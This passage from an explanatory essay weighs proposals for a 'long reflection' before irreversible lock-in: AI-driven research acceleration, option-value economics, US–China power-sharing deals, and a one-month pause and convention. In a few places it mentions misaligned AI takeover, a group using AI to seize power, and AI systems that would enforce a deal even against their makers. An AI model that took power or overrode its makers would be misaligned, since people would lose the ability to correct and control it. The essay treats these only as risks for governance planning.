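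Over longer periods, physical limits would prevent growth at today's rate. At 3% a year, output would grow by a factor of about 10¹²⁸ in 10,000 years, while the observable universe contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. A 10,000-year reflection would therefore take place mostly in an economy growing much more slowly than today's, whether or not anyone banned growth, so the difficult part is the first few centuries.

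Defenders can reply that a long reflection would not have to rule out as much as critics assume. Hanson is concerned with any change that is irreversible in practice, but under Finnveden and colleagues' definition, lock-in happens only when far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. Nobody can uninvent the railway, for example, but monarchies, democracies and communist states have all used it. People could go on getting richer and changing their minds during a long reflection as long as they avoided a short list of acts, such as sending probes to other stars or building AI systems to enforce one set of values permanently. Hanson allows something close to this, since he accepts that it might be possible to slow change in a few areas for a limited time, but he objects to stopping change in all areas for centuries.

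A short list leaves gaps, however. If one country grows at 3% a year and another at 2%, the first grows about sevenfold relative to the second over 200 years without breaking any rule, and could then rewrite the list. No one can be sure in advance which acts belong on the list, either; the first farmers, for example, would have had no reason to include farming.

Defenders might also point out that our ancestors lived with slow change, making much the same kind of stone hand axe for more than a million years. But nobody had to forbid them from making anything better, whereas a modern authority would be holding back people who knew what they were missing. Even a reflection that never ended might be preferable to a takeover by misaligned AI, but anyone who defends it on those grounds has given up the claim that it keeps the future open.

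Goldstein and Salib suggest that liberal societies have already been engaged in a long reflection for centuries. Elections, markets and open argument constantly revise people's views of what is valuable, so Goldstein and Salib ask what new process advocates of a long reflection want. The obvious answer is protection against steps that ordinary politics can't correct, such as launching a probe at 99% of the speed of light.

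### A century of change in a decade

All these arrangements would take time to negotiate. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort worldwide grows by about 4% a year. In 2025 they estimated that the number of AI systems companies could run at a given level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year, because the available computing power was growing 2.5-fold and each system needed only a tenth as much of it as the year before.

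Suppose that AI and people each contribute one unit of research effort this year. If AI's contribution grows about 25-fold a year while the human contribution barely changes, their combined effort rises from 2 units to about 26 next year and 626 the year after. Growth this fast would soon run into shortages of chips and electricity, and discoveries tend to get harder as the easy ones run out. But a few such years might be enough for lock-in to happen before a stable interval begins.

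*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates how this would affect decisions with a scenario in which the events of 1925 to 2025 happen in ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought the Americans would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

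People would still think at their usual speed during such a decade. It would be like living through the twentieth century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. If a treaty took five years to negotiate, fifty years' worth of new technology would arrive before it came into force.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some of these problems can be left to AI, because other preparations will have been pointless if superintelligence turns out misaligned, and an aligned superintelligence can solve the remaining problems better than we can. But they think people should start work now on a problem if it will arrive before AI that can help with it, or if a good opportunity to deal with it will close before then. They also favor doing whatever makes helpful AI arrive sooner, reach more people and get used by decision-makers.

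| Problem | Can it wait for better AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drugs | Yes | AI would soon outdo anything that people found by hand |
| Nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably come late, though a few people should build up expertise |
| A group using AI to seize power | No | Less advanced AI may be enough, and the group would then control the superintelligence |
| Rules for autonomous weapons | No | Governments are setting precedents now |
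| Who runs governments and AI companies | No | Replacing them can take years |
| A promise to share power | No | The winner has no reason to make it afterwards |
| How to divide up other star systems | Yes, if nobody launches first | AI could help people to deliberate about the rules |

The last row is closest to a long reflection. It shows that people could postpone a huge decision, provided they had already agreed to hold back the launches. The third row shows the danger that someone could seize power in the meantime. They would then decide whether there was an interval at all, and a later AI that obeyed them could not restore the balance of power.

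Good advice might also go unused. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that rules on procurement and secrecy kept many American and British officials from using the best models in 2025, and that politicians often choose advisers for their loyalty. A superintelligent adviser that simply confirmed its user's opinions would not slow anyone down.

### How fast AI is moving

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on work relevant to AI research and found that the models are improving rapidly and that the improvement is becoming harder to measure. Time horizons on METR's original chart doubled every four months, or rose eightfold each year,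 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The updated chart adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

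AI is improving much less evenly at tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. If this pattern continues, people will face hard choices created by AI before it can help them much in thinking about what they want.

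AI is already speeding up its own development in at least one company. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and reported in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Human researchers still direct the work. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence for this figure from the public version of the report. METR warns that its measure covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

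In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of its research. AI wrote more than 75% of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed human work, according to the article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). The company's index of its models' abilities had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the data are consistent with either a moderate acceleration or none.

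Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports that by late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, was crediting self-improvement with the recent leap in its models' abilities. He may have had newer evidence, but he also had a commercial reason to sound confident. The October assessment relied on a survey of 12 senior staff, which isn't strong evidence either.

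Naam thinks, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that benchmarks give a misleading picture of actual research. In OpenAI's records of its own work, the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

A doubling of AI progress at one company is well short of a tenfold acceleration across all technology, so the evidence doesn't yet establish MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast. But the original plan has a timing problem even if progress is much slower than they forecast. The shortest proposals for a long reflection last centuries. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* cites forecasts on the website Metaculus that gave AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. On those forecasts, a reflection lasting centuries would very probably have to come after AGI, unless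 governments stopped its development.

MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, which leaves room for a stable interval before lock-in. But an expected fall of one third could mean very different things. There might be a one in three chance that this century settles everything and a two in three chance that it settles nothing. In that case, a stable interval would probably still be possible in 2100, with every option intact. Or the century might be certain to remove a third of the variance, which would reduce the standard deviation by only 18%. A period of reflection would then begin with most of the future still open but some possibilities already gone. MacAskill's figure is a personal judgement and does not distinguish between these cases.

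### Reflection carried out by AI

AI might also make a long interval unnecessary by doing the reflecting itself, which Stocker regards as the best answer to his objections. He cites estimates from the literature on simulated worlds that all the humans who have ever lived performed about 10³⁶ mental operations in total, and that a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² per second. MacAskill's debate of 10 billion people over 10,000 years amounts to 100 trillion person-years. That is about 20 times all human experience so far, assuming 100 billion people have lived for an average of 50 years, so the computer could perform as many mental operations as the debate in 20 millionths of a second.

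No one is about to build such a machine, but 10 billion AI systems, each thinking 10,000 times as fast as a person, could do the same 100 trillion person-years of thinking in one year. An interval of a year or less would greatly reduce the problem of defection and allow ordinary economic growth to continue.

Stocker has two answers. The first is that somebody would have to build the computer, and the world could take a disastrous and irreversible step in the meantime. This is a serious difficulty, because a machine that can reflect on everyone's behalf is no help if a group seizes power a year before the machine is ready. The second is that a reflection lasting a few days would remove the long middle phase from Ord's account of history. That hardly matters to anyone who simply wants humanity to choose well, as Stocker more or less admits when he guesses that Ord would be pleased.

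Faster reasoning is also not necessarily better, even if there are answers to find. Present models are worse than people at judging philosophical arguments, and running them for a million years would not necessarily improve their judgement. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, but no comparable check exists for claims about what is valuable. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI systems will build a record of reliable answers in forecasting and mathematics, and that people might then trust them on more controversial subjects. That trust could be misplaced, because a system might forecast every election correctly and still have absorbed its developer's moral mistakes.

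Goldstein and Salib ask what would happen if the AI's verdict were very different from what people believe. Society could force everyone to obey it, but then whoever built and launched the system would be imposing a form of lock-in. Or the AI could publish its conclusions and argue for them, with no special power to carry them out. Goldstein and Salib prefer the second option but doubt that it would have much effect, because the AI might not convince people. Someone in 1700 would probably not have accepted today's views on slavery or women's rights after an hour's conversation, however good the arguments.

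If people must agree before anyone acts on the AI's verdict, the interval has to last until they do. Suppose the AI finishes in an hour but most voters take 20 years to accept its verdict. If the interval had a 0.1% chance of breaking down each year, it would have a 98% chance of lasting that long. But if technology were advancing at ten times its normal speed, those 20 years would bring 200 years' worth of new ways to break it.

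## What waiting gains and what it costs

Even a lasting period of stability would be worth having only if people learned something during it that changed what they did afterwards. Economists worked out the value of this kind of waiting in the 1970s while studying forests and wilderness.

### Option value

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published a paper on when to develop wild land if the development, such as flooding a valley for a reservoir, can't be undone. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Both papers found that planners who treat the average of the possible outcomes as certain will make irreversible choices too often.

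Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument with two periods. A planner can develop a piece of land now, in which case it stays developed, or decide in the second period, when the value of each use will be known. Let *X* be the value of developing the land, and let leaving it alone be worth 0. A planner who expects to learn nothing can get only the larger of E[*X*] and 0, where E means the average over all the possibilities. A planner who will know *X* before choosing gets the average of the larger of *X* and 0. The difference is the option value of waiting:

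option value = E[max(*X*, 0)] − max(E[*X*], 0).

The value of learning more before choosing is never negative, because someone who has learned more can still make the choice they would have made in ignorance. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

Suppose humanity is considering an irreversible policy, such as giving every future settlement the same constitution. The policy has a 60% chance of being worth +100 and a 40% chance of being worth −100. Acting now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100, or 20 on average. If people wait until they know the truth, they adopt the policy only if it is good, which is worth 0.6 × 100, or 60 on average. The option value of waiting is therefore 40, even though acting now already has a positive expected value.

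The OECD defines this quantity, which economists also call quasi-option value, as the value of the information that people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. It is zero if they learn nothing. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. But waiting alone doesn't provide some kinds of knowledge. For example, nobody knows how a society of people who live for a thousand years would behave, and centuries of debate might reveal less than one small community of such people. A reflecting society would therefore need reversible experiments, and a ban on all change would remove much of the reason to wait.

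The case for keeping options open is clearest when the choice is all or nothing, and it can be weaker when people choose how much to develop. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it still holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails if people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later.

### If someone else acts first

Arrow and Fisher's planner controls the land, so nobody else can build on it in the meantime. Humanity has no guarantee that some group won't lock in its own preferred outcome during the wait. Suppose the chance of this is *q* and the outcome is worth −50. Waiting is then worth 60(1 − *q*) − 50*q*, or 60 − 110*q*, which is more than 20 only if *q* is below 40/110, or about 0.36.

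If the risk is the same every year and we learn the truth only at the end of the wait, this limit determines the longest worthwhile wait.

| Yearly chance that someone else acts first | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9 years |
| 1% | 45 years |
| 0.1% | 450 years |
| 0.01% | 4,500 years |

MacAskill's 10,000-year debate would be worthwhile only if the yearly risk were below about 0.0045%, even if it were certain to find the right answer. The limit also depends on how bad the rival outcome is. If that outcome were worth −500, waiting would be worthwhile only for *q* below 7%, but if it were worth 0, *q* could be as high as 67%.

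### How reliable the answer would be

The calculation so far assumes that waiting ends in certainty, which moral philosophy is unlikely to provide. Suppose instead that the verdict is right with probability *a*, whether the policy is good or bad. People who follow the verdict adopt a good policy with probability 0.6*a* and a bad one with probability 0.4(1 − *a*), so waiting is worth 100*a* − 40. If there is no risk that anyone else acts first, waiting beats acting now only when *a* exceeds 0.6. The policy already has a 60% chance of being good, so a verdict less reliable than that gives people no reason to reject it.

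| Chance that the verdict is right | Value of waiting if nobody else can act first | Waiting pays if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 0% |
| 70% | 30 | 12.5% |
| 80% | 40 | 22% |
| 90% | 50 | 30% |
| 100% | 60 | 36% |

Much of the dispute about the long reflection concerns how high *a* could be. In an interview that Stocker quotes, MacAskill hoped that if there is a correct moral view, extremely well-informed people with a vast amount of time would converge on it. There is some reason to hope so, because many moral disagreements are really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, because they expect different consequences. Better evidence could settle such disputes, and AI could point out mistakes in reasoning that people would recognise once they saw them. Bostrom has compared the best philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, and suggested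 that philosophy progresses slowly because human brains are badly suited to it.

MacAskill has since become more doubtful. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would come to hold the right moral view and be motivated to act on it. They don't think today's agreement about health, wealth and freedom is good evidence that people would. These things are useful for almost any purpose, so people with very different ultimate aims all want them. The agreement could end once everyone has plenty of them and has to decide what to use them for. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters might want a future of uniform bliss, which could look nearly worthless to someone who cares about people having desires and fulfilling them. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same place will still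 be close together after ten metres, but they could be far apart after 100 miles.

Past moral progress is weak evidence too. People with modern values approve of the changes that led to those values, and if the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, its citizens' descendants might have seen a different trend as progress. Some agreement also came from pressure. In 1890, after the US government had pushed the Mormon Church for years to give up polygamy, the church's president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Even the real progress may not extend to the remaining problems, because many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting and organising. The roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter every day can't do that, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain.

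Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people's moral views are unlikely to converge, whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may be so alien that people would avoid learning them, or would learn them and not want to act on them. If there are none, people who reflect from different starting points have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who became classical utilitarians, and so wanted to maximise happiness, would have to agree on which of countless possible experiences were best and which kinds of brain or computer produced them most efficiently.

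People might also ignore a correct verdict. Someone may buy their partner a birthday present even though they suspect that, after years of moral reflection, they would give the money to strangers instead. Greater wealth might not change this. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, which is only around 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return. In the example, suppose the verdict is right 90% of the time, but people have only a 50% chance of following it and otherwise adopt the policy regardless. Waiting is then worth 35 instead of 50, and the highest acceptable *q* falls from 30% to 18%.

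These are strong reasons to doubt that reflection would lead most people to the best possible future. MacAskill himself expects that, if humanity survives, the future will achieve only 5% to 10% of its potential value on average. But waiting can be justified even if people remain far from full agreement on the ideal future. Reflection only has to be more reliable than the opinions people already hold, and recognising even one more error on the scale of slavery could justify a long delay.

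Waiting could also help people bargain with each other even if they never come to agree. Suppose that most people want a comfortable, familiar sort of utopia and a minority want to create as much happiness as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and each would get almost everything it wanted. People with different values can make such a trade, but they first need to know what they value.

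### Values that cannot be combined

Stocker doubts there is a single answer to find. He cites the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that things of real value can be incompatible. Classical and Christian ideals have both shaped Western culture for two thousand years, yet nobody has built a state on the classical ideal without systematically violating Christian morality. The classical world was itself divided, since Athens gave many citizens a say in politics while Sparta had kings and compulsory military service.

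If Berlin is right, the policy in the example might be worth +100 by one set of values and −100 by another, with both sets equally genuine. No discovery would show that one number was the true one, so it would make no sense to ask how likely a verdict was to be right. People could still learn what they would lose with each choice, and Berlin's view also allows them to rule out societies that are bad by every serious standard. But an irreversible choice between Athens and Sparta would be no easier after 10,000 years.

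Stocker also doubts that thinkers in a long reflection would be impartial. Aristotle defended slavery while living in a society that depended on it. If people had created and destroyed trillions of conscious AI systems to reach the long reflection, its philosophers might find reasons to think that those systems didn't matter. Adding more philosophers or more centuries would not remove a bias that all the philosophers shared. If most errors in moral thinking come from shared biases, *a* may stop rising long before the reflection ends.

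### How much a mistake would matter

Goldstein and Salib think that fixed values may do less harm than the literature on lock-in assumes. Markets promote welfare even when buyers and sellers are selfish, because each party to a trade expects to gain from it. A future whose values never improved could therefore still be among the best available if its people traded in well-governed markets. In the example, suppose that markets raise the value of a bad policy from −100 to −20. Acting now is then worth 52, the option value falls from 40 to 8, and waiting is better only if *q* is below about 7%.

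Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the economic theorems behind this argument measure welfare by how well people satisfy their preferences. If pleasure, friendship or art matters in itself, people with bad values might efficiently buy the wrong things. A more serious problem is that markets respond only to those who can pay. Chickens have no money, and a digital mind designed by its owner to enjoy servitude would never bid for its freedom. If the locked-in values gave such beings no protection, a more efficient market could leave them worse off.

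Goldstein and Salib also reply to the worry that people will avoid unwelcome moral truths. People who avoid conversation so that they won't be persuaded will win few converts, while those who preach may hear a better argument. Moral progress should therefore continue in an open society, as long as true ideas spread better than merely catchy ones. But this argument works only if isolation puts people at a disadvantage. A government with no rivals and no need for converts could refuse to listen for as long as it liked.

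### The cost of delay

Waiting also wastes energy, even if nobody does anything wrong, because stars burn whether or not anyone uses them. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many lives this energy could support. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If 10 billion people could live around each one, it would hold 10²³ people at a time. If a life lasts about a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion possible lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ possible lives per second.

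Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters far more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years wastes at most about 1% of the time available. Someone who wants to maximise the number of good lives should therefore accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce existential risk by a single percentage point. At that rate, a 10,000-year reflection would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good future by a thousandth of a percentage point, and would do more harm than good if it lowered that chance by the same amount. On this view, the value of the reflection depends almost entirely on what people learn and on whether someone else acts first.

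People who are alive now lose much more by waiting. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who cares mainly about existing people has to balance the risk of catastrophe against the risk that those people will die of old age before the benefits arrive. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) works this out in detail, leaving aside the interests of people who might never exist. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could make everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, the average person's remaining life expectancy would rise from about 40 years to about 1,400. Launching it immediately would then give people a higher life expectancy than never building it, as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years.

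Waiting for a safer launch may be even better, depending on how quickly the risk falls. In a simple version of Bostrom's model, about a fortieth of people die each year, so another year of safety work is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a successful launch by more than a fortieth of its current value. If the risk falls from 50% to 45%, the chance of success rises from 50% to 55%, an increase of a tenth, and waiting is worthwhile. If the risk falls only to 49.5%, the chance of success rises by just a hundredth, and waiting loses more life than it saves. Slow progress on safety is therefore usually a reason to launch sooner, unless the risk is so high that it is better never to launch.

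Most of Bostrom's models recommend waiting for months or a few years. Several favour reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before deploying it widely, because researchers would learn most once they had the actual system to study. They could then learn by testing the system as well as by waiting, whereas Arrow and Fisher assumed that information simply arrives with time. When testing is possible, the best plan is a rule to launch early if the tests go well and wait longer if they don't. The length of a long reflection could likewise depend on what people were still learning.

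People would disagree about the right delay even if they agreed on the facts, because old, ill or poor people have less to lose from an early launch and more to lose from a late one than young and comfortable people do.

Bostrom's figures are a strong reason not to make people wait centuries for medicine, but a long reflection might not require that. Curing cancer doesn't require settling other galaxies, so people could take the cures and postpone irreversible choices, with little loss to anyone alive. But AI that could end ageing might also be able to keep a government in power forever, so launching it could save lives but also raise *q*.

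### Agreements that have to come early

Some agreements are possible only while the parties don't know how things will turn out. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (March 2026) argues that an intelligence explosion will create many cases like this, so a rule against all early commitments would waste a great deal of value.

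Its main example is a power-sharing deal between the United States and China, like the one MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest. Suppose that without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units of resources, leaving the other with 1, and that each has an even chance of winning. Suppose also that each side's satisfaction is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Winning gives a satisfaction of 4 and losing gives 0, for an average of 2. A guaranteed 100 units would also give 2, so each side should prefer any guaranteed amount above 100 to the gamble, and an even split would give it 5,000. A government that valued every unit equally would, as before, gain nothing from the deal.

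Both sides would accept the even split over a wide range of odds. If one side's chance of dominance is *p*, its gamble is worth 4*p*, while 5,000 units are worth log₁₀ 5,000, or about 3.7. It accepts the split if 4*p* is at most 3.7, so *p* can be at most about 92%. The same limit applies to the other side's chance, 1 − *p*, so *p* must be at least about 8%. Outside this range, the stronger side would insist on more than half.

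| Stronger side's chance of dominance | Least it would accept | Least the weaker side would accept | Left to share out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 70% | 631 | 16 | 9,353 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Waiting is valuable because people can learn what is good, but they can also learn who will win, which destroys the basis for this bargain. On average, waiting therefore reduces the amount left to share, even when one side is already ahead. Suppose the stronger side has an 80% chance of dominance, which leaves 8,409 units to share, and next year's news is equally likely to move that chance to 70% or 90%. The average amount left will then be 7,685, because bad news for the weaker side reduces the amount by more than good news increases it.

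Individuals could make similar deals about the results of moral reflection. In one of Forethought's examples, a certain moral theory has a 10% chance of being true, and Ava believes that resources will do 100 times as much good if it is. Ben doesn't care either way, and each of them will own 50 units. Ben promises Ava all his units if the theory is true, in return for 6 of hers if it is false. His expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4, while the good that Ava expects to do rises from 545 to about 1,040. They might ask a trusted AI system to decide who has won. Once everyone knew the answer, one of them would have nothing to gain from the trade.

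### Objections to early agreements

No court could enforce a deal between the United States and China, so whichever of them pulled ahead could break it and keep everything. A reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Forethought's summary of the paper, objects that powerful parties have often broken earlier promises. Forethought suggests that the two countries could grow at the same pace, so that no single breach would be decisive, or build AI systems that would enforce the deal even against their makers. Either arrangement could fail if one side secretly built up its strength.

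If a broken deal returned both sides to the original even gamble, each would gain from signing, however small the chance that the other kept its word. But a country that trusted the deal might stop competing, and a betrayal would then leave it with 1 unit. In that case, it should sign only if it thinks the other side is at least 54% likely to keep its word, since 0.54 × 3.7 is about 2.

People may also sign a deal before they understand what they are giving up. Forethought is more concerned about people who later realise they should never have made a bet, as many Russians did after selling their privatisation vouchers, than about people who regret losing a fair one. It suggests testing whether people understand a deal, allowing a later judge to cancel deals that were foolish from the start, and limiting how much anyone can stake to, say, 10% of their future resources. Such a limit protects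 people from ruin but removes most of the gains. The tests would be harder to apply to governments, because their leaders would be signing for citizens who might never have agreed and for generations not yet born.

Forethought argues for voluntary deals generally on the assumption that they make nobody else worse off. This is true in its model of the two powers, because one of them takes everything if there is no deal. In reality, there may be a chance that neither comes to dominate. Suppose that chance is 20%, and other countries, home to about four fifths of humanity, would then hold 5,000 units. Those countries would lose 1,000 units on average if a pact divided the world between the United States and China. Spain and Portugal made a similar bargain in the Treaty of Tordesillas.

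At even odds, each of the two powers needs only a little more than 100 units to prefer a deal, so both would still gain if they kept 1,000 each and gave the other 8,000 to everyone else. But they are uncertain only about which of them will win. Both know that they are not among the countries left out, and those countries may have nothing to offer or threaten that would get them a share.

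## Proposals for gaining time to reflect

No government is likely to commit itself now to centuries of reflection, so MacAskill suggests starting with a month. Early in an intelligence explosion, the country that leads in AI would stop developing more advanced systems for one month. By the end, the country's leaders might see that they needed another month, and later perhaps several more. This is another use of lock-in escape velocity, because each pause gives people time to decide on the next. They would make each decision with more knowledge, and better advice from AI, than anyone has today.

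### How a month could grow

How long a pause could last depends on whether its extensions get longer. A one-month pause extended by a month at a time would need 1,199 extensions to last a century. Even with a 99% chance of approval each time, its chance of lasting that long would be about six in a million. If each extension is instead twice as long as the period before it, ten extensions bring the total to about 170 years, and a 90% chance of approval each time gives the pause a 35% chance of reaching that total. The later votes would be much harder to win, though, since the tenth would be for another 85 years.

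MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in February 2026 that the time to pause is when AI can do AI research at about human level. He said progress could then be at its fastest and most dangerous, but AI could also be more helpful, and more governments would have noticed the danger. Researchers could also study systems just one generation short of the most dangerous ones.

He opposes a ban on new training runs today. Slower companies and countries would catch up with the leaders, and all of them could keep stockpiling chips. Once somebody broke the ban, more competitors would have more computing power, which would make the intelligence explosion faster. He finds limits on computing power more promising, though he has similar worries about them.

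### The convention

In a research note that Forethought published in January 2026, MacAskill proposed that the United States promise in advance to pause for a month once AI crossed a defined threshold, and to hold an international convention during that month. The note carries a warning that it is unfinished and that he did not expect to take it further.

A panel of leading experts would decide when AI had crossed the threshold, guided by technical tests, investment in AI and economic statistics. They would have to act before AI posed a serious risk of takeover and before any country was far more powerful than the rest, while threats such as withholding chip-making equipment were still effective. They would also have to wait until an intelligence explosion was clearly close and AI could help the delegates deliberate. MacAskill wants a single declared moment because politicians and campaigners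 find it easier to respond to an event than to a gradual acceleration.

Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not try to steal AI models. The most important would be China and some European countries. They could contribute to the discussion, but the United States would probably have the final say, much as it did over the UN Charter.

The delegates would draft treaties on matters that have few rules or none:

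- limits on further AI development, and on who may have superintelligence;
- new weapons, and new methods of surveillance and persuasion;
- resources in space, and newly valuable ones on Earth, such as the deuterium in seawater that could fuel fusion reactors;
- how to protect democracy, and people's incomes, once nobody needs human soldiers or workers; and
- what rights digital minds should have.

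MacAskill has also sketched a bolder version, in which the leading country invites every other country to help write a constitution for the world after AGI. If a month proved too short, the delegates could adopt a temporary constitution that lapsed after a year, and negotiate again. Much would depend on which rules applied if they failed to agree by then. If there were none, the strongest country could wait for the year to end. If the old rules stayed in force, the countries that benefited from them could block any change. One answer is to fall back on a minimal set of rules that nobody likes much, such as a ban on launches to other stars, so that everyone has a reason to keep negotiating.

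### Objections to the pause and the convention

People who want fast progress may see a short pause as the start of a long one, and MacAskill openly hopes that it might be. Suppose a company's investors would tolerate a three-month delay but expect each one-month pause to have an 80% chance of leading to another. They should expect the pauses to last five months in total, so they will oppose even the first. A fixed maximum would reassure them, but it would also remove the plan's main attraction. Hiding the aim of a longer pause would be dishonest and would probably fail now that MacAskill has published it.

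The American government might also refuse to give up a month of its lead. MacAskill replies that a pause would make other countries less likely to steal American models, cut off supplies or attack. He adds that politicians already in power have reason to fear an upheaval. He accepts that the plan would fail if the lead was very short, or if the explosion took only days or weeks. A reader of the note warns that the panel might declare an intelligence explosion when progress had met some benchmark but was not exploding. After another false alarm or two, the next declaration would be easy to ignore.

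A month is very little time for so much work. The delegates who wrote the US Constitution took nearly four months to design a government for thirteen states. MacAskill expects experts to prepare drafts beforehand, as they often do for new constitutions, and AI to speed up the rest. But whoever wrote the best drafts would have much influence over the result, as Pasvolsky's committee did over the UN Charter.

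Verification may be the hardest problem. Inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can tell whether someone is using them to train a new model or run an old one. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* argues that spies would soon discover a large breach, so countries would face the same choice repeatedly and could punish cheating. Suppose that each of two countries gains 3 units a month while both pause, a country that secretly cheats gains 5, and each gains only 1 after the pause collapses. If cheating is discovered after a month, it brings no net gain as long as the competition has at least a 50% chance of continuing from each month to the next. If discovery takes six months, that chance must be at least 89%. If six months of cheating could produce a decisive lead, the other country might never be able to punish it.

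Researchers have proposed ways to make a much longer pause verifiable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) centers on a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips. Scher and his co-authors admit that the political will for this does not exist, and that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective.

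In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers, among them William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of Berkeley, proposed what they call a hardwired pause. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved models. As Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* explains, training might then stop for about ten years while people kept using existing AI. The plan would gradually retire the old chips, which addresses MacAskill's worry about stockpiles.

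Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by members of the same group, points out that a single Dutch firm makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Someone trying to train a model well beyond the frontier would have to hide hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. That helps inspectors during a ten-year pause but not during a one-month pause, which would end before they finished searching. This advantage also depends on how much training methods improve. If the number of chips needed fell by two thirds each year, a training run that needs 300,000 chips today would need about 1,200 after five years.

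Even a perfectly verified convention could entrench the interests of whoever attended. The Treaty of Tordesillas ignored the people who lived in the lands it divided, and MacAskill's delegates would be deciding about digital minds and future generations, who could not send delegates of their own. He considered giving other countries more power but judged it much less feasible. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would instead have a citizens' assembly decide how fast AI development proceeds. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and governments. It would have a better claim to speak for everyone, but the United States would have less reason to obey it. Under MacAskill's plan, the country most able to carry out the convention's decisions would also have the most to gain from slanting them. Forethought's *The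 International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the convention as potentially feasible but leaves open whether enforcement would work.

### Viatopia

The convention needs some idea of its goal. MacAskill proposed one in January 2026, which he calls viatopia. He compares humanity to lost adventurers who climb to higher ground before choosing a route. Viatopia could take the form of a long reflection, but he now thinks it unwise to assume that reflection must take a long time, because superintelligence could do so much of the thinking quickly.

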